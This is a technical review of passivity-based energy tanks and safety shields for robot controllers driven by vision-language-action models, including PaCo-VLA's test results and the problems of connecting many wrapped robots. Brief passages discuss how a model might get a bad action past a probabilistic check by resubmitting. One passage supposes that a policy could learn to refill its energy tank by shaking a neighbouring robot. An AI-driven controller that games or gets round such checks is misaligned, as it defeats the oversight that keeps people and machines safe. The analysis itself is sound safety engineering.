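In contact, a delay can also increase the force. If a hand moves towards a surface at 0.1 m/s and the surface is closer than the model estimated, the target position travels 27 mm past the surface during a 273 ms delay. A virtual spring of 1,000 N/m then presses with 27 N. Such forces can go unnoticed in success rates. *SPECOLA* (2026) reports a simulated task in which the VLA π0.5 turned on a stove and put a pot on it in all 50 runs, but in 47 of them the contact force exceeded a limit of 140 N while a finger pressed the stove's button.

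### What the model proposes

In PaCo-VLA, the model proposes which object, slot and material the instruction refers to, what stage the task has reached, and whether the robot should recover from an error. It also proposes a virtual mass, damping and stiffness for each of six axes (three directions and three rotations). It doesn't command the motors or the movement. Instead, the stage selects a motion primitive, a type of movement shared across tasks, and an admittance controller executes it with the parameters the shield permits.

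Cao and colleagues left OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, unchanged and trained only an added module of 2.57 million parameters on data from 30 episodes. The cameras deliver images at 10 Hz and the model's side sends proposals at 50 Hz, so several consecutive proposals can be based on the same image. The shield and the admittance controller run at 250 Hz.

### From proposal to permitted parameters

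A gate first checks that every number in the proposal is finite, that the proposal is no more than 0.3 s old, and that its context still matches the current task. If a check fails, the software substitutes a recovery proposal that keeps or lowers the virtual mass, raises the damping, lowers the stiffness and pauses progress through the task.

The 0.3 s limit is long compared with the contact. At 0.05 m/s, a hand travels 15 mm in that time, and the connector in the robot experiments has to travel only 16 mm. A proposal can therefore pass the freshness check even if the model made it before the robot touched anything. The limit for force readings is shorter, at 0.05 s.

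The shield then clips each parameter to a fixed range. For the translational axes, the ranges are 0.1 to 10 kg for mass, 5 to 500 N·s/m for damping and 0 to 2,000 N/m for stiffness.

The next check concerns growing mass. On each axis the controller simulates $M\dot v + Dv + Kx = F$, where $F$ is the measured force and $x$ and $v$ are the displacement and velocity relative to a reference position. If the parameters change over time, the virtual energy $V = \tfrac12Mv^2 + \tfrac12Kx^2$ changes at the rate

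$$\dot V = Fv - \left(D - \tfrac12\dot M\right)v^2 + \tfrac12\dot K x^2.$$

A growing mass acts like a negative damper of strength $\tfrac12\dot M$. The shield therefore requires enough damping to outweigh it by a margin $d$:

$$2D_k - \frac{M_k - M_{k-1}}{T} \ge 2d.$$

The default settings are $d = 2$ N·s/m and $T = 4$ ms. Raising the mass from 2 to 3 kg in one cycle requires a damping of at least 127 N·s/m. If the proposed damping is lower, the shield raises it. A jump from 2 to 8 kg would require 752 N·s/m, which is above the permitted range, so the shield sets the damping to 500 N·s/m and lets the mass grow by only about 4 kg.

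### Paying for mass and stiffness

The energy tank charges for increases in mass and stiffness. It first receives the energy that the virtual dampers have removed since the last cycle, up to a cap. The shield then calculates the most energy that the proposed change could add:

$$A = \tfrac12\sum_i \Delta M_i^+\,\bar v_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_i \Delta K_i^+\,\bar x_i^2.$$

Here $\Delta M_i^+$ and $\Delta K_i^+$ are the increases on axis $i$, with decreases counted as zero, and $\bar v_i$ and $\bar x_i$ are upper bounds on speed and displacement. With $e$ for the energy in the tank, $\varepsilon$ for its floor and a safety factor $c = 1.2$, the shield applies the fraction

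$$\beta = \min\left(1,\; \frac{e - \varepsilon}{cA}\right)$$

of the change, and the tank pays $c\beta A$. If nothing increases, $A$ is zero and the whole change goes through.

Suppose the model proposes raising the stiffness on one axis from 200 to 1,200 N/m, and the displacement bound is 5 cm. The change could add $\tfrac12 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 1.25$ J, and the shield requires 1.5 J from the tank to allow it in full. If the tank holds only 0.6 J above its floor, $\beta$ is 0.4 and the stiffness rises to 600 N/m. The remaining 600 N/m requires another 0.9 J, which the tank must first collect from the dampers. At a steady 0.05 m/s, a damper of 100 N·s/m supplies 0.25 W, so this takes about 3.6 s.

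The tank deducts enough energy for the worst case. If the spring is stretched by only 1 cm, the full change adds 0.05 J, but the tank still deducts 1.5 J. Using one fraction for all the parameters also has a drawback. When the tank is at its floor, a proposal that stiffens one axis slightly and softens another has no effect, so the robot stays stiff on the axis the model proposed to soften. The shield could avoid this by scaling down only the increases. The recovery proposal doesn't have this problem because it increases neither mass nor stiffness.

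The energy checks don't limit force, so protection against excessive force depends on a separate monitor that reads the sensor at the wrist. A sideways force of 15 N slows the robot to 40% of its speed, and 25 N stops it. The monitor has similar limits for torque and impulse, and slows the robot when the force rises faster than 6,000 N/s, or 24 N in a single control cycle.

### The theorem and its assumptions

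Let $V_k$ be the energy in the virtual masses and springs at step $k$, and $e_k$ the energy in the tank. Cao and colleagues prove that for any finite proposal, the applied parameters stay within their ranges, the damping condition holds, the tank stays between its floor and its cap, and

$$(V_k + e_k) - (V_{k-1} + e_{k-1}) \le F_k^\top v_k\,T + \nu_k,$$

where $\nu_k$ is a numerical error. The proof has two parts. Changing the parameters adds at most $\beta A$ to the virtual energy, while the tank pays $c\beta A$, which is at least as much. Between changes, the proof assumes that the simulated system loses at least the energy credited to the tank, apart from the error $\nu_k$. The theorem therefore takes it for granted that the controller is nearly passive with fixed parameters, and proves that changing them under the tank's rule adds no further energy.

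The damping condition plays no part in this energy bound, since the tank already pays for added mass. It is an extra precaution.

The theorem also needs the following assumptions:

- The mass, damping and stiffness are diagonal, so each axis has its own values and does not affect the others, and they stay constant within a cycle.
- Displacements and speeds stay within their bounds. If the spring in the example were stretched by 10 cm instead of 5 cm, the full change would add 5 J while the tank charged 1.5 J.
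- The numerical error is small. The theorem puts no limit on it, and an error of 0.1 mJ per cycle would add up to 90 J in an hour.
- The shield has not terminated the run. What happens after an emergency stop is outside the theorem.

The theorem uses velocity relative to the reference position, which the motion primitive moves. Suppose the reference moves forward at 20 mm/s and the hand keeps pace with it while pushing with 15 N. The hand delivers 0.3 W to the object, but the relative velocity is zero, so the theorem's energy balance does not include this power. A virtual spring with a moving anchor has the same gap. The tank limits the energy that the model can add by changing the robot's compliance, but not the energy it can add by moving the reference. As with other admittance controllers, the guarantee also requires the real arm to follow the simulated motion closely.

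Cao and colleagues call the shield "proposal-independent". Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that a safety guarantee deserves that description only if the check defines a set of permitted actions that contains no bad ones and the model has no way around the check. A check that is right 95% of the time about any given action isn't enough, because the model can keep submitting new actions. With ten independent attempts, the probability that a bad action gets through is already 40%.

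PaCo-VLA's energy calculation meets this standard under the theorem's assumptions, because it holds for every finite proposal. The context check is less certain to meet it, because detecting that the model has chosen the wrong object takes judgment and the model produces 50 proposals a second.

### Tests of the shield

Cao and colleagues fed the shield 1,000 adversarial proposals and found no passivity violations. Without the projection, which adjusts proposals to satisfy the checks, 50.5% produced violations. A violation here means breaking the damping condition, which the projection enforces by construction. The test confirms that the code implements the algebra correctly, but it doesn't measure energy.

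PaCo-VLA was compared with simpler controllers on a simulated connector task, with 192 matched trials per controller. A trial counted as safe if it stayed within the limits on force, torque and passivity throughout.

| Controller | Task success | Safe trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed admittance | 0% | 97.9% |
| Rule-based admittance | 25.5% | 100% |
| Passivity observer | 25.0% | 99.0% |
| Energy tank | 26.0% | 99.5% |
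| Force scheduling | 0% | 95.8% |
| PaCo-VLA | 31.8% | 95.3% |

PaCo-VLA succeeded in 61 trials and the ordinary energy tank in 50, but this difference could be due to chance. PaCo-VLA had the lowest safety rate of the six controllers, with nine unsafe trials compared with one for the tank. None of the controllers violated the passivity condition, so these unsafe trials must have exceeded a force or torque limit.

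Five other learned policies ran with and without the safety projection. OpenVLA, Octo and π0.5 follow language instructions, while Diffusion Policy and ACT learn movements by imitation. OpenVLA had 1,200 trials per condition, and the others had 144.

| Policy | Success without projection | Success with it | Safe without projection | Safe with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0.75% | 73.1% | 82.7% |
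| Octo | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.4% | 1.4% | 99.3% | 100% |
| ACT | 6.9% | 8.3% | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 26.4% | 26.4% | 87.5% | 95.8% |

The π0.5 result is the best evidence for the projection, since the policy was the same in both conditions. Unsafe trials fell from 18 to 6, and successes stayed at 38. The OpenVLA result is less encouraging, because more than a sixth of its trials were unsafe even with the projection. It's also unclear which part of the shield helped. These policies output movements, and Cao and colleagues don't explain how a projection designed for mass, damping and stiffness applies to them.

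PaCo-VLA was safe in every trial of both groups. It succeeded in 24.1% of the trials in the OpenVLA comparison and 73.6% in the other. The two groups used different tests, so each rate can be compared only with the rates of other policies in the same group.

### Same shield, different proposals

Further simulations kept the shield and robot the same and changed only the source of the proposals, with 144 trials per source. With live images and instructions, PaCo-VLA succeeded in 141 trials and was safe in all of them. With random proposals, it never succeeded, and only 79.2% of the trials were safe.

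The theorem doesn't limit force, so the 30 unsafe trials don't contradict it. With any setting in the permitted ranges, the robot can be passive and still press too hard. A spring of 2,000 N/m reaches the 25 N limit when the connector is 12.5 mm out of line, whereas one of 200 N/m reaches it at 125 mm. A random proposal can easily contain the stiffer spring. The force monitor stops the robot only after the force has crossed the limit, when the trial already counts as unsafe. The energy bound didn't depend on the model, but part of PaCo-VLA's good safety record in these tests came from a model that proposed sensible settings.

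Success depended on the model even more. Cao and colleagues scrambled the instructions, masked the images, named the wrong object and supplied outdated context, among other changes. None of the nine altered conditions produced a success, although nearly all the trials with outdated context were still safe. Cao and colleagues conclude that success comes from live language and vision rather than from the shield or the recovery behaviour. That is plausible, but the uniform zeros are a little odd, since a robot that guesses among a few targets should sometimes guess right. The scoring may not have counted lucky guesses.

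A simulated wiping task separated the model's contribution from that of the lower layers more clearly. PaCo-VLA wiped the correct target in the instructed way in 140 of 144 trials, while a controller that received only the compliance settings did so in 9. Both completed the wiping path in every trial. The lower layers could carry out the wiping without the model, but the model had to specify what to wipe and how.

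### Connectors and charging plugs

Cao and colleagues compared three controllers at inserting a connector with a real six-joint arm, running 30 trials with each. One of them, the nonsemantic controller, had the same kind of shield but no information from the model.

| Controller | Reached contact | Inserted the connector |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsemantic, with shield | 16 | 11 |
| Energy tank | 20 | 18 |
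| PaCo-VLA | 30 | 27 |

PaCo-VLA was also more accurate, with a final sideways error of 0.18 mm compared with about 0.62 mm for the other two. But in trials that reached contact, the energy tank inserted the connector in 18 of 20 and PaCo-VLA in 27 of 30, or 90% for both. Most of PaCo-VLA's advantage over the tank therefore came from reaching contact more often, and these trials provide little evidence that its choice of compliance helped afterwards.

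No trial with any of the three controllers crossed a force threshold, so the hardware test doesn't show a difference in safety. The hardware test had no condition with the shield off, and in the contact simulations Cao and colleagues never ran PaCo-VLA's own proposals without it, so how much the shield protects this model is still unknown.

In a separate test with an electric-car charging plug, PaCo-VLA succeeded in 17 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 4 of 30. The two systems differ in both model and interface, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone.

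### Other ways to handle compliance

In *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues, 2026), a learned policy chooses the movement and a layer beneath it chooses the stiffness. If the robot moves at less than a quarter of the commanded speed for 0.4 s, the layer treats it as stuck and slowly stiffens the virtual spring. It adds stiffness only in the direction of the policy's commanded motion, which it computes by averaging the action chunk. An energy tank must supply the energy for the added stiffness.

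In tests on a real arm that unscrewed bottle caps and pushed a nut along a groove, the layer raised success from 31 to 54 of 60 trials. At the highest resistance in the pushing task, the median peak force in unwanted directions was 18.3 N with the layer, compared with 47.5 N for a robot stiff in every direction. The tank started with 3 J and never fell below 1.88 J. Its floor was 0.1 J, so it never blocked anything. The improvement came from the stiffening, and the experiment doesn't show how the robot would behave with an empty tank. The passivity proof also covers only the added stiffness. Cufino and colleagues treat the policy's moving target as an outside input, as the PaCo-VLA theorem in effect does, but they cap the distance between the target and the hand at 5 cm, which limits how far the policy can stretch the spring.

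Several similar systems do not track energy. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model to set the stiffness about once a second, and a 1,000 Hz loop reduces it to as little as a fifth of that value when the measured force is too high. Average success in simulation under a 30 N limit rose from 9.86% to 17.29%. But the system does not account for the energy added when the stiffness is restored, so the controller can add energy repeatedly if the force hovers around the threshold.

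*CompVLA* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA to send stiffness values directly to an impedance controller. The stability proof for the original controller assumes fixed gains and no outside force, but CompVLA varies the stiffness during contact. *CR-VLA-Force* (2026) filters the stiffness and limits how it can vary to keep the controller stable.

*Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) uses energy estimates from demonstrations to choose fixed controller gains for a finished policy before the robot runs. Because the stiffness doesn't change at runtime, the robot needs no tank for stiffness changes, but it can't stiffen when a part gets stuck. The policy can still add energy by moving its target.

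## Connecting several wrapped systems

A robot with an energy wrapper may have to share a load or a workbench with robots from other makers, running policies that nobody has tested together. The two-system proof suggests that such combinations need no joint analysis, because a group of passive machines is itself passive if the connections between them neither create nor destroy power. Many roboticists go further and argue that a robot with unknown partners must be passive, a claim they call "passivity as must".

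### The destabilizing partner

The claim rests on a converse of the two-system proof, which states that for every robot that isn't passive, some passive environment makes it unstable. Colgate and Hogan (1988), in *Robust control of dynamically interacting systems*, proved this for linear robots with one input and one output. According to Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, the 1988 proof applies the Nyquist test, which uses a feedback loop's response at every frequency to determine whether the loop is stable. If the robot isn't passive, one can construct a passive environment that makes the loop fail the test.

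Folkertsma and Stramigioli give a proof that also covers nonlinear robots. Suppose that some sequence of forces $u(t)$ on the robot's hand draws unlimited energy out of it, while the hand moves at velocity $v(t)$ in response. The destabilizing partner plays back this sequence and keeps the energy in a store with state $z$:

$$\dot z = -\frac{uv}{z}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(\tfrac12z^2\right) = -uv.$$

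The store gains the energy that the robot gives up. The equations are those of an energy tank, with a recorded sequence in place of the policy. If the sequence has to put 2 J into the robot before any energy comes back, a store that starts with slightly more than 2 J never runs empty. The partner is then passive, but its stored energy grows without limit.

Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, put the result more cautiously: for any amount of energy $K$, some passive partner can extract more than $K$. They also give an example that needs no recording. A mass $m$ has a damping coefficient $d$, which is negative if its motor pushes in the direction of motion. It is attached to a spring of stiffness $k$ whose stretch $q$ leaks away at a rate $r$:

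$$m\dot v = -dv - kq, \qquad \dot q = v - rq.$$

With $m = 1$ kg and $d = -0.5$ N·s/m, the mass isn't passive. Its motion still dies out if it is attached to a spring that leaks at $r = 1$ per second and is stiffer than 0.5 N/m. With a stiff spring that doesn't leak, the mass oscillates and its energy doubles about every 1.4 s. Someone who tested the mass only with leaky springs of the first kind would conclude that it was stable.

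### How much passivity a partner needs

Passivity alone doesn't limit how strongly a machine responds to a continuing disturbance. A frictionless mass on a frictionless spring is passive, but someone who keeps pushing it in time with its oscillation can make the swings as large as they like. To rule this out, Khong and van der Schaft require the robot to dissipate at least $\varepsilon v^2$ watts, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. If it starts from rest and holds any passive object initially at rest, an outside force $e$ then satisfies

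$$\varepsilon\int v^2\,dt \le \int ev\,dt,$$

and it follows that the root-mean-square velocity is at most $1/\varepsilon$ times the root-mean-square force. With 5 N·s/m of damping, a 10 N disturbance can't produce more than 2 m/s, whatever passive object the robot is holding.

Khong and van der Schaft prove that this extra dissipation is also necessary if a single such limit is to hold for every passive environment. Their proof covers only certain linear systems, so it doesn't apply to most neural policies. *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) shows that ordinary passivity is enough for stability if every environment dissipates some energy itself, though the limit on the response can then differ between environments.

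A robot with an energy tank gets this extra dissipation from joint friction and any damping outside the tank, minus whatever the tank recycles. Manufacturers who want to guarantee more than a finite energy bound therefore have to state how much of the dissipated energy the tank does not recycle.

### Objections to "passivity as must"

A slightly active robot may work for years with ordinary doors and tables, because real environments aren't arbitrary. A partner that plays back a recording tailored to one robot would be unusual in a kitchen, and Folkertsma and Stramigioli concede that it might never occur in practice.

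But they also point out that the partner could be a second controlled robot. This weakens the objection for wrapped policies, because an arbitrary policy inside a tank can produce any sequence of forces that the tank's energy allows, including the destabilizing one. A policy with a refilling tank could even benefit from finding such a sequence, because it might learn to fill its tank by shaking a certain unwrapped neighbour and so have more energy for its own task.

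Califano and colleagues question whether the distinction between passive and active environments matters much when a robot performs a complex task. They suggest relaxing the passivity requirement and using tanks to monitor energy and power, instead of restoring passivity regardless of the consequences. A designer who knows the other systems can test the combination directly. The argument for passivity is strongest when those systems are unknown, as when machines from different makers are connected.

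The two-system proof doesn't apply when the partner is active, but a passivity margin can cover a limited amount of activity. If the partner injects at most $av^2$ watts and the robot dissipates at least $bv^2$, the pair can't gain energy as long as $b \ge a$. If the partner instead always pushes in the direction of motion with 2 N, and the robot has 5 N·s/m of damping, the partner supplies $2v$ watts and the damping removes $5v^2$, so the partner can drive the motion only up to 0.4 m/s. Both cases require comparing the partner's activity with the robot's margin, which is a little of the joint analysis that passivity was supposed to avoid.

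A finite energy budget cannot sustain walking, so a walking robot needs a semi-passive controller or regular tank refills, both of which give up strict passivity. Another option is to let the legs draw energy freely and put a tank only at the hand that holds the shared load. This protects the partner from energy passing through the hand, but not from being struck by the legs.

### Is a person passive?

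Roboticists usually assume that a person holding a robot is passive. Since a person can also push on purpose, roboticists usually treat the intended push as an outside force and ask only whether the mechanical response of the person's arm is passive.

In *Linearity, Time Invariance, and Passivity of a Novice Person in Human Teleoperation*, Black and Salcudean (2025) studied whether engineers can treat the novice as a passive part of the control loop. In human teleoperation, the novice wears a headset that displays a virtual tool, and moves a real tool to match it. A remote expert controls the virtual tool, for example to guide an ultrasound examination.

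Twelve people followed computer-generated movements for six minutes each, at frequencies up to about 0.63 Hz. Black and Salcudean modelled each person's tool as a mass $m$ tied to the virtual tool by a spring $k$ and a damper $b$. At angular frequency $\omega$, the ratio of the real tool's motion to the virtual tool's is

$$H = \frac{k + jb\omega}{k - m\omega^2 + jb\omega},$$

where $j$ is the imaginary unit. The passivity test requires the real part of $H$ to be non-negative. The fitted models passed up to about 4.6 Hz, seven times the highest frequency in the data. Black and Salcudean acknowledge that this is an extrapolation, but consider it irrelevant in practice because people can hardly follow movements that fast.

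However, $H$ relates two motions, and their product isn't mechanical power. A mass, a spring and a damper are passive at every frequency when passivity is measured by force and velocity at the same point. The loss of passivity above 4.6 Hz therefore comes from the choice of variables, not from energy that the person adds.

The direct test has the same problem. Black and Salcudean multiplied the virtual tool's position and velocity by the real tool's, and added up the products over time. The total rose for everyone, but it can't fall if someone tracks the virtual tool perfectly, because every term is then a square. The result mostly confirms that people tracked the tool well. The total was also positive in a version that included forces.

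The study also assumed that participants were focused, able to follow the movement and trying to do so. Its results may help in designing this kind of teleoperation, but they are weak evidence about someone who grips a robot arm, gets startled and pulls. For a wrapped robot, it is safer to treat a person as a source of energy that the robot's tank doesn't limit.

### Adding up the budgets

Now suppose that $N$ wrapped robots are connected in any arrangement. For robot $i$, let $E_i(0)$ be the initial mechanical energy, $e_{0,i}$ the energy budget, $s_i$ the possible overdraft in one step and $\delta_i$ the meter's largest error. Whatever one robot gives another cancels in the sum, so if nobody refills the tanks, the group can deliver at most

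$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(E_i(0) + e_{0,i} + s_i + \delta_i\right)$$

joules to everything outside it, beyond what it receives. Each maker can calculate its own term without knowing anything about the other robots. This is the main benefit of passivity for connected machines.

The bound grows with the number of robots, though. Ten robots with energy budgets of 6 J each can deliver 60 J, possibly all in one place. One robot can accelerate a 10 kg cart to 1.1 m/s on its budget, but ten pushing together can bring it to about 3.5 m/s without any of them exceeding its own budget. Power limits add up in the same way, so ten robots limited to 2 W each can deliver 20 W.

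Ten robots could each have a budget of 0.6 J to keep the total at 6 J, but this may be less than the energy each robot's task needs. The robots' initial mechanical energy can also exceed their budgets. If ten raised arms each store 19.6 J, they can release another 196 J by falling.

Tanks that refill can concentrate energy in one robot. If nine robots push against the tenth while its motors resist, its tank collects the energy they use. Without friction or a cap, that tank could end up with all 60 J. A 6 J cap or a no-refill tank prevents this, but ten robots can still push the same cart.

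Every robot has to be passive for the connection to work without further analysis. *Converse passivity theorems* (Khong and van der Schaft) proves that a feedback connection of two systems, with an outside input at each, is passive only if both systems are passive. A well-damped neighbour may stabilize a robot without a wrapper, but then someone has to analyse the two together. For larger networks, the paper leaves the converse of the stability result to future work.

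### Refills by separate supervisors

Refills remove the fixed bound, as they do with a single tank. If ten supervisors each add 6 J a minute, the group's total allowance grows by 3,600 J an hour.

Separate supervisors can also keep a conflict going, and one supervisor's refills can remove the energy limit on another maker's robot. Suppose robot A tries to move a shared object back and forth, and robot B resists with 20 N. At 0.1 m/s, A delivers 2 W and empties a 6 J tank in 3 s. A's supervisor refills the tank because the task is unfinished, and this repeats every 3 s. Without friction, all of this energy goes into B's tank as B's motors brake the motion. After an hour, B's tank would hold more than 7,200 J if it had no cap, although B's maker gave it 6 J and B's supervisor never added any.

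A cap on B's tank would limit what B could later release, but A could still supply energy indefinitely. All the supervisors could instead draw refills from one reserve of $R$ joules, which would keep the total finite by adding only $R$ to the bound. The robots' makers would then have to agree on who controls the reserve and how much each robot may take.

### Connections that conserve power

When two robots touch, the contact itself conserves power, as in the two-system proof, so their makers don't need to agree on anything. If the surfaces slip, friction only removes energy.

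Hogan's *Interaction Stability* shows that an impedance controller can use the wrong arm lengths, even badly wrong ones, without losing stability, as long as it uses the same wrong model to calculate the hand's position and to convert forces into joint torques. The result also covers contact at an unexpected place, such as the forearm, which is likely when robots from different makers work close together.

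Software connections have no such physical protection. A link that triples the force must divide the velocity by three to conserve power. If it passes on the velocity unchanged, every joule that enters comes out as three. Two makers who use different units or axes can introduce the same kind of error by accident. Delays also create energy, unless the link keeps the separate energy totals that delayed teleoperation uses.

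The pattern of connections matters too. Hogan shows that feedback and parallel connections conserve power, but that a cascade, in which one system's output becomes the next one's input, does not. Three simple controllers show the consequences. Each turns its input $u$ into an output $y$ according to

$$\dot y = -y + gu,$$

where $g$ is positive. Each is passive, with stored energy $y^2/(2g)$. Two of them in a negative feedback loop are stable for any $g$, because each sends its output to the other and the exchanges cancel. Now let three form a ring, with each output feeding the next controller and one sign reversed. The exchanges no longer cancel, since controller 2 receives controller 1's output but sends nothing back to it. The ring is stable only for $g < 2$. At $g = 3$, the signals oscillate and grow by about 65% every second.

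Passive controllers can therefore form an unstable group if they simply pass messages along. Joining machines safely without analyzing them jointly requires conditions on the connections as well as passivity in every unit.

### Signals whose product is not power

Many controllers exchange subgoals, schedules or text rather than force and velocity. Folkertsma and Stramigioli note that in signal-based control the numbers of inputs and outputs may not even match, and when they don't, there is no obvious product to calculate. But the mathematics of passivity doesn't require physical energy. A designer may choose a different quantity for the product and a different storage function, and the two-system proof works the same way.

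Suppose two warehouse controllers exchange a requested flow of parcels $p$ and a priority score $c$. Their designers could treat $pc$ as the "power" passing between them and give each controller a tank that drains as it sends power out. For this to work, both controllers have to calculate $pc$ from the same values at the same time and count it with opposite signs. Each tank must also supply everything its controller sends through this port without going negative. Any other channel between the controllers, such as a text field in the same message, would bypass the meter, just as an unmetered gripper bypasses a tank on the arm.

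The hardest requirement is that limiting the stored total should also limit unsafe behaviour. In mechanics, limiting kinetic energy limits speed. In the warehouse, where the request rate is multiplied by a priority score, a request for a thousand parcels a minute adds nothing to the total if the score is zero, so the total can stay within its limit while the conveyor jams. The designers would have to choose a pair of variables whose stored total rises when something goes wrong. The choice of pair matters even in mechanics, since a mass driven by a force is passive if its output is velocity but not if its output is position.

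Khong and van der Schaft mention electrical networks and adaptive control as other uses of passivity theory, but these are uses of the theory, not of a runtime wrapper. Califano and colleagues' paper is about robots, and the eleven application areas it lists for energy tanks are all in robotics. It is unclear whether anyone has run a passivity observer on a non-mechanical system.

### Tanks shared among robots

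Roboticists have used tanks to let groups of robots cooperate in more ways than passive couplings allow. For instance, a coupling that makes one robot follow another without pulling back on it doesn't conserve power. In *On the Use of Energy Tanks for Multi-Robot Interconnection*, Riggio, Fantuzzi and Secchi (2018) used a tank to build a link that can impose any dynamic coupling between two passive systems while keeping the pair passive. They tested it in simulations and experiments.

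Energy can also appear when the links in a group change. Suppose a virtual spring of 10 N/m keeps two drones about 2 m apart. If an obstacle breaks the link while the spring is relaxed and the link returns when the drones are 3 m apart, the spring suddenly stores 5 J that nothing supplied. The software can draw that energy from a tank or delay the reconnection. In *Bilateral Teleoperation of Groups of Mobile Robots with Time-Varying Topology* (2012), Franchi, Secchi and colleagues let robots split from and rejoin a group at any time while keeping the group stable. They simulated a mixed fleet of flying and ground robots with a human operator, and ran an experiment with four quadrotors.

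Energy control can also help a group stay together. In *Bilateral Teleoperation of Groups of UAVs with Decentralized Connectivity Maintenance*, Robuffo Giordano, Franchi and colleagues controlled the energy that drones exchange so that the group stayed connected and avoided collisions. In *Controlling the interaction of a multi-robot system with external entities*, Sabattini, Secchi and Fantuzzi (2018) temporarily changed the couplings between robots so that the group exchanged the desired forces with poorly known external objects or machines, while preserving passivity throughout.

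*Passivity-Based Adaptive Force-Impedance Control for Modular Multi-Manual Object Manipulation* (Shahriari, Birjandi and Haddadin, 2022) presents a modular control law for a single arm that also works when several arms hold one object. This is close to what arms from different makers would need to work together, although all the arms in the paper still run the same kind of controller.

*Two-Layer-Based Multiarms Bilateral Teleoperation Architecture* (Minelli, Piccinelli and colleagues, 2023) uses one shared tank to keep a multi-arm system passive despite communication delays. With a shared tank, the energy budget doesn't grow with the number of robots. If ten robots share 6 J, they can inject only 6 J between them, apart from overdrafts and meter errors. But one robot can use up the energy that another needs, and every robot depends on the others' meters. If one meter overstates the energy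 its robot returned, any of the ten can use the excess. Makers who don't trust each other's measurements may prefer separate tanks, even though the total budget is larger.

None of this multi-robot work tests the claim about different makers, because in each case one team designed the control for the whole group. Truong and colleagues connected two separately trained policies through one moving board in their marble maze, but they did not use energy wrappers or measure energy. It is unclear whether anyone has joined several independently trained policies with a separate wrapper around each. The maze would be a good place to start because engineers could wrap both policies without retraining them, then compare energy and success with the wrappers on and off.

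## How passivity differs from safety in contact

Passivity limits the net energy that a robot has given out through a port since it started. Contact safety limits the force, pressure or impact energy at one moment and one place on the body. *Control Barrier Functions for Singularity Avoidance in Passivity-Based Manipulator Control* (2021) notes that passivity is "often considered a necessary condition for safety". Califano and colleagues reject this view and point out that safety during contact has no single mathematical definition, because it depends on the task, the machine and the hazard.

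A passive controller can release a lot of stored energy in one movement. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, tied the hand of a Franka Panda arm to its base with a string. They moved the anchor of a 200 N/m virtual spring up by 25 cm, so the arm pulled on the string with 50 N and the spring held 6.25 J. When they released the string, the hand shot upwards and the arm's kinetic energy reached about 1.7 J. A virtual spring and damper with a fixed anchor is passive, and this movement didn't violate passivity because the energy was already in the spring.

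The opposite case is a robot that isn't passive but is too weak to injure anyone. For example, a small arm with a padded tip and 50 g of moving mass could stroke back and forth at 0.1 m/s and press with at most 1 N. Someone who resists it lightly can receive up to 0.1 W, or 360 J an hour, for as long as the arm has power. No finite energy store could supply that indefinitely, so the arm isn't passive, but its kinetic energy never exceeds 0.25 mJ.

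### From pain thresholds to motion energy

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people, sets limits on force and pressure for each region of the body. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, includes the same limits. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) critically review these limits and retrace how limits on motion are derived from them.

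The model is a collision between two masses. The robot, with effective mass $m_R$ and speed $v$, hits a body region with effective mass $m_H$ that is initially at rest. A spring of stiffness $k$ between them represents the tissue. The tissue is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed, and conservation of momentum implies that the spring then holds

$$\tfrac12\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_Rm_H}{m_R+m_H}.$$

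A spring compressed by a force $F$ stores $F^2/(2k)$. Keeping the force below $F_{\max}$ therefore requires

$$v \le \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \tfrac12m_Rv^2 \le \left(1+\frac{m_R}{m_H}\right)\frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}.$$

If the body part is trapped against a wall, it can't recoil. This is equivalent to an infinite $m_H$, so the factor in brackets becomes 1.

For the back and shoulders, $k$ is 35 N/mm and $m_H$ is 40 kg. The force limit is 420 N for contacts shorter than half a second and 210 N for longer ones. A Panda arm has an effective mass of about 5.5 kg by the specification's formula. If the person can recoil, the arm may move at up to 1.0 m/s, with 2.9 J of kinetic energy. If the person is trapped, the longer-contact limit applies and the arm may move at up to 0.48 m/s, with 0.63 J.

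An energy tank can enforce such a limit if its budget is small enough. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, simulated an arm that started at rest and drew all its kinetic energy from a refilling tank. The tank made 1.6 J available while the arm was near a person's chest, and 2.5 J once the shoulders were closer. The arm exceeded the speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 m/s calculated from the specification, and Benzi and colleagues conclude that those limits are generally too cautious.

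That comparison mixes two force limits. Their chest values of 140 N and 25 N/mm give an energy limit of 0.39 J. The 1.6 J figure corresponds to 280 N, the limit for brief contacts, which would raise the speed limit from 0.29 m/s to 0.58 m/s. At least part of the gain in speed therefore came from a looser force limit.

The simulation also left out joint friction, which would drain the tank of a real arm. At 0.5 W of friction loss, 1.6 J would last about three seconds of movement unless other software compensated for the friction. The energy limit only increased during the simulation. If a person's chest came close to an arm that already carried 2.5 J, this tank could scale the command down to zero, but that wouldn't slow the arm. Benzi and colleagues leave a safety proof for changing limits to future work.

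### Filtering kinetic energy directly

Califano, Logmans and Roozing limit kinetic energy without a tank. Their software calculates the arm's kinetic energy $K$ from its joint speeds and a model of its inertia. A control barrier function then restricts the torques $w$ so that $K$ stays below $K_{\max}$. With gravity compensation running separately, the condition is

$$w^\top\dot q \le \eta\,(K_{\max} - K).$$

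The smallest correction is a damper, as it is for the closest passive command. When $K$ exceeds the limit, the right-hand side is negative and the motors have to brake.

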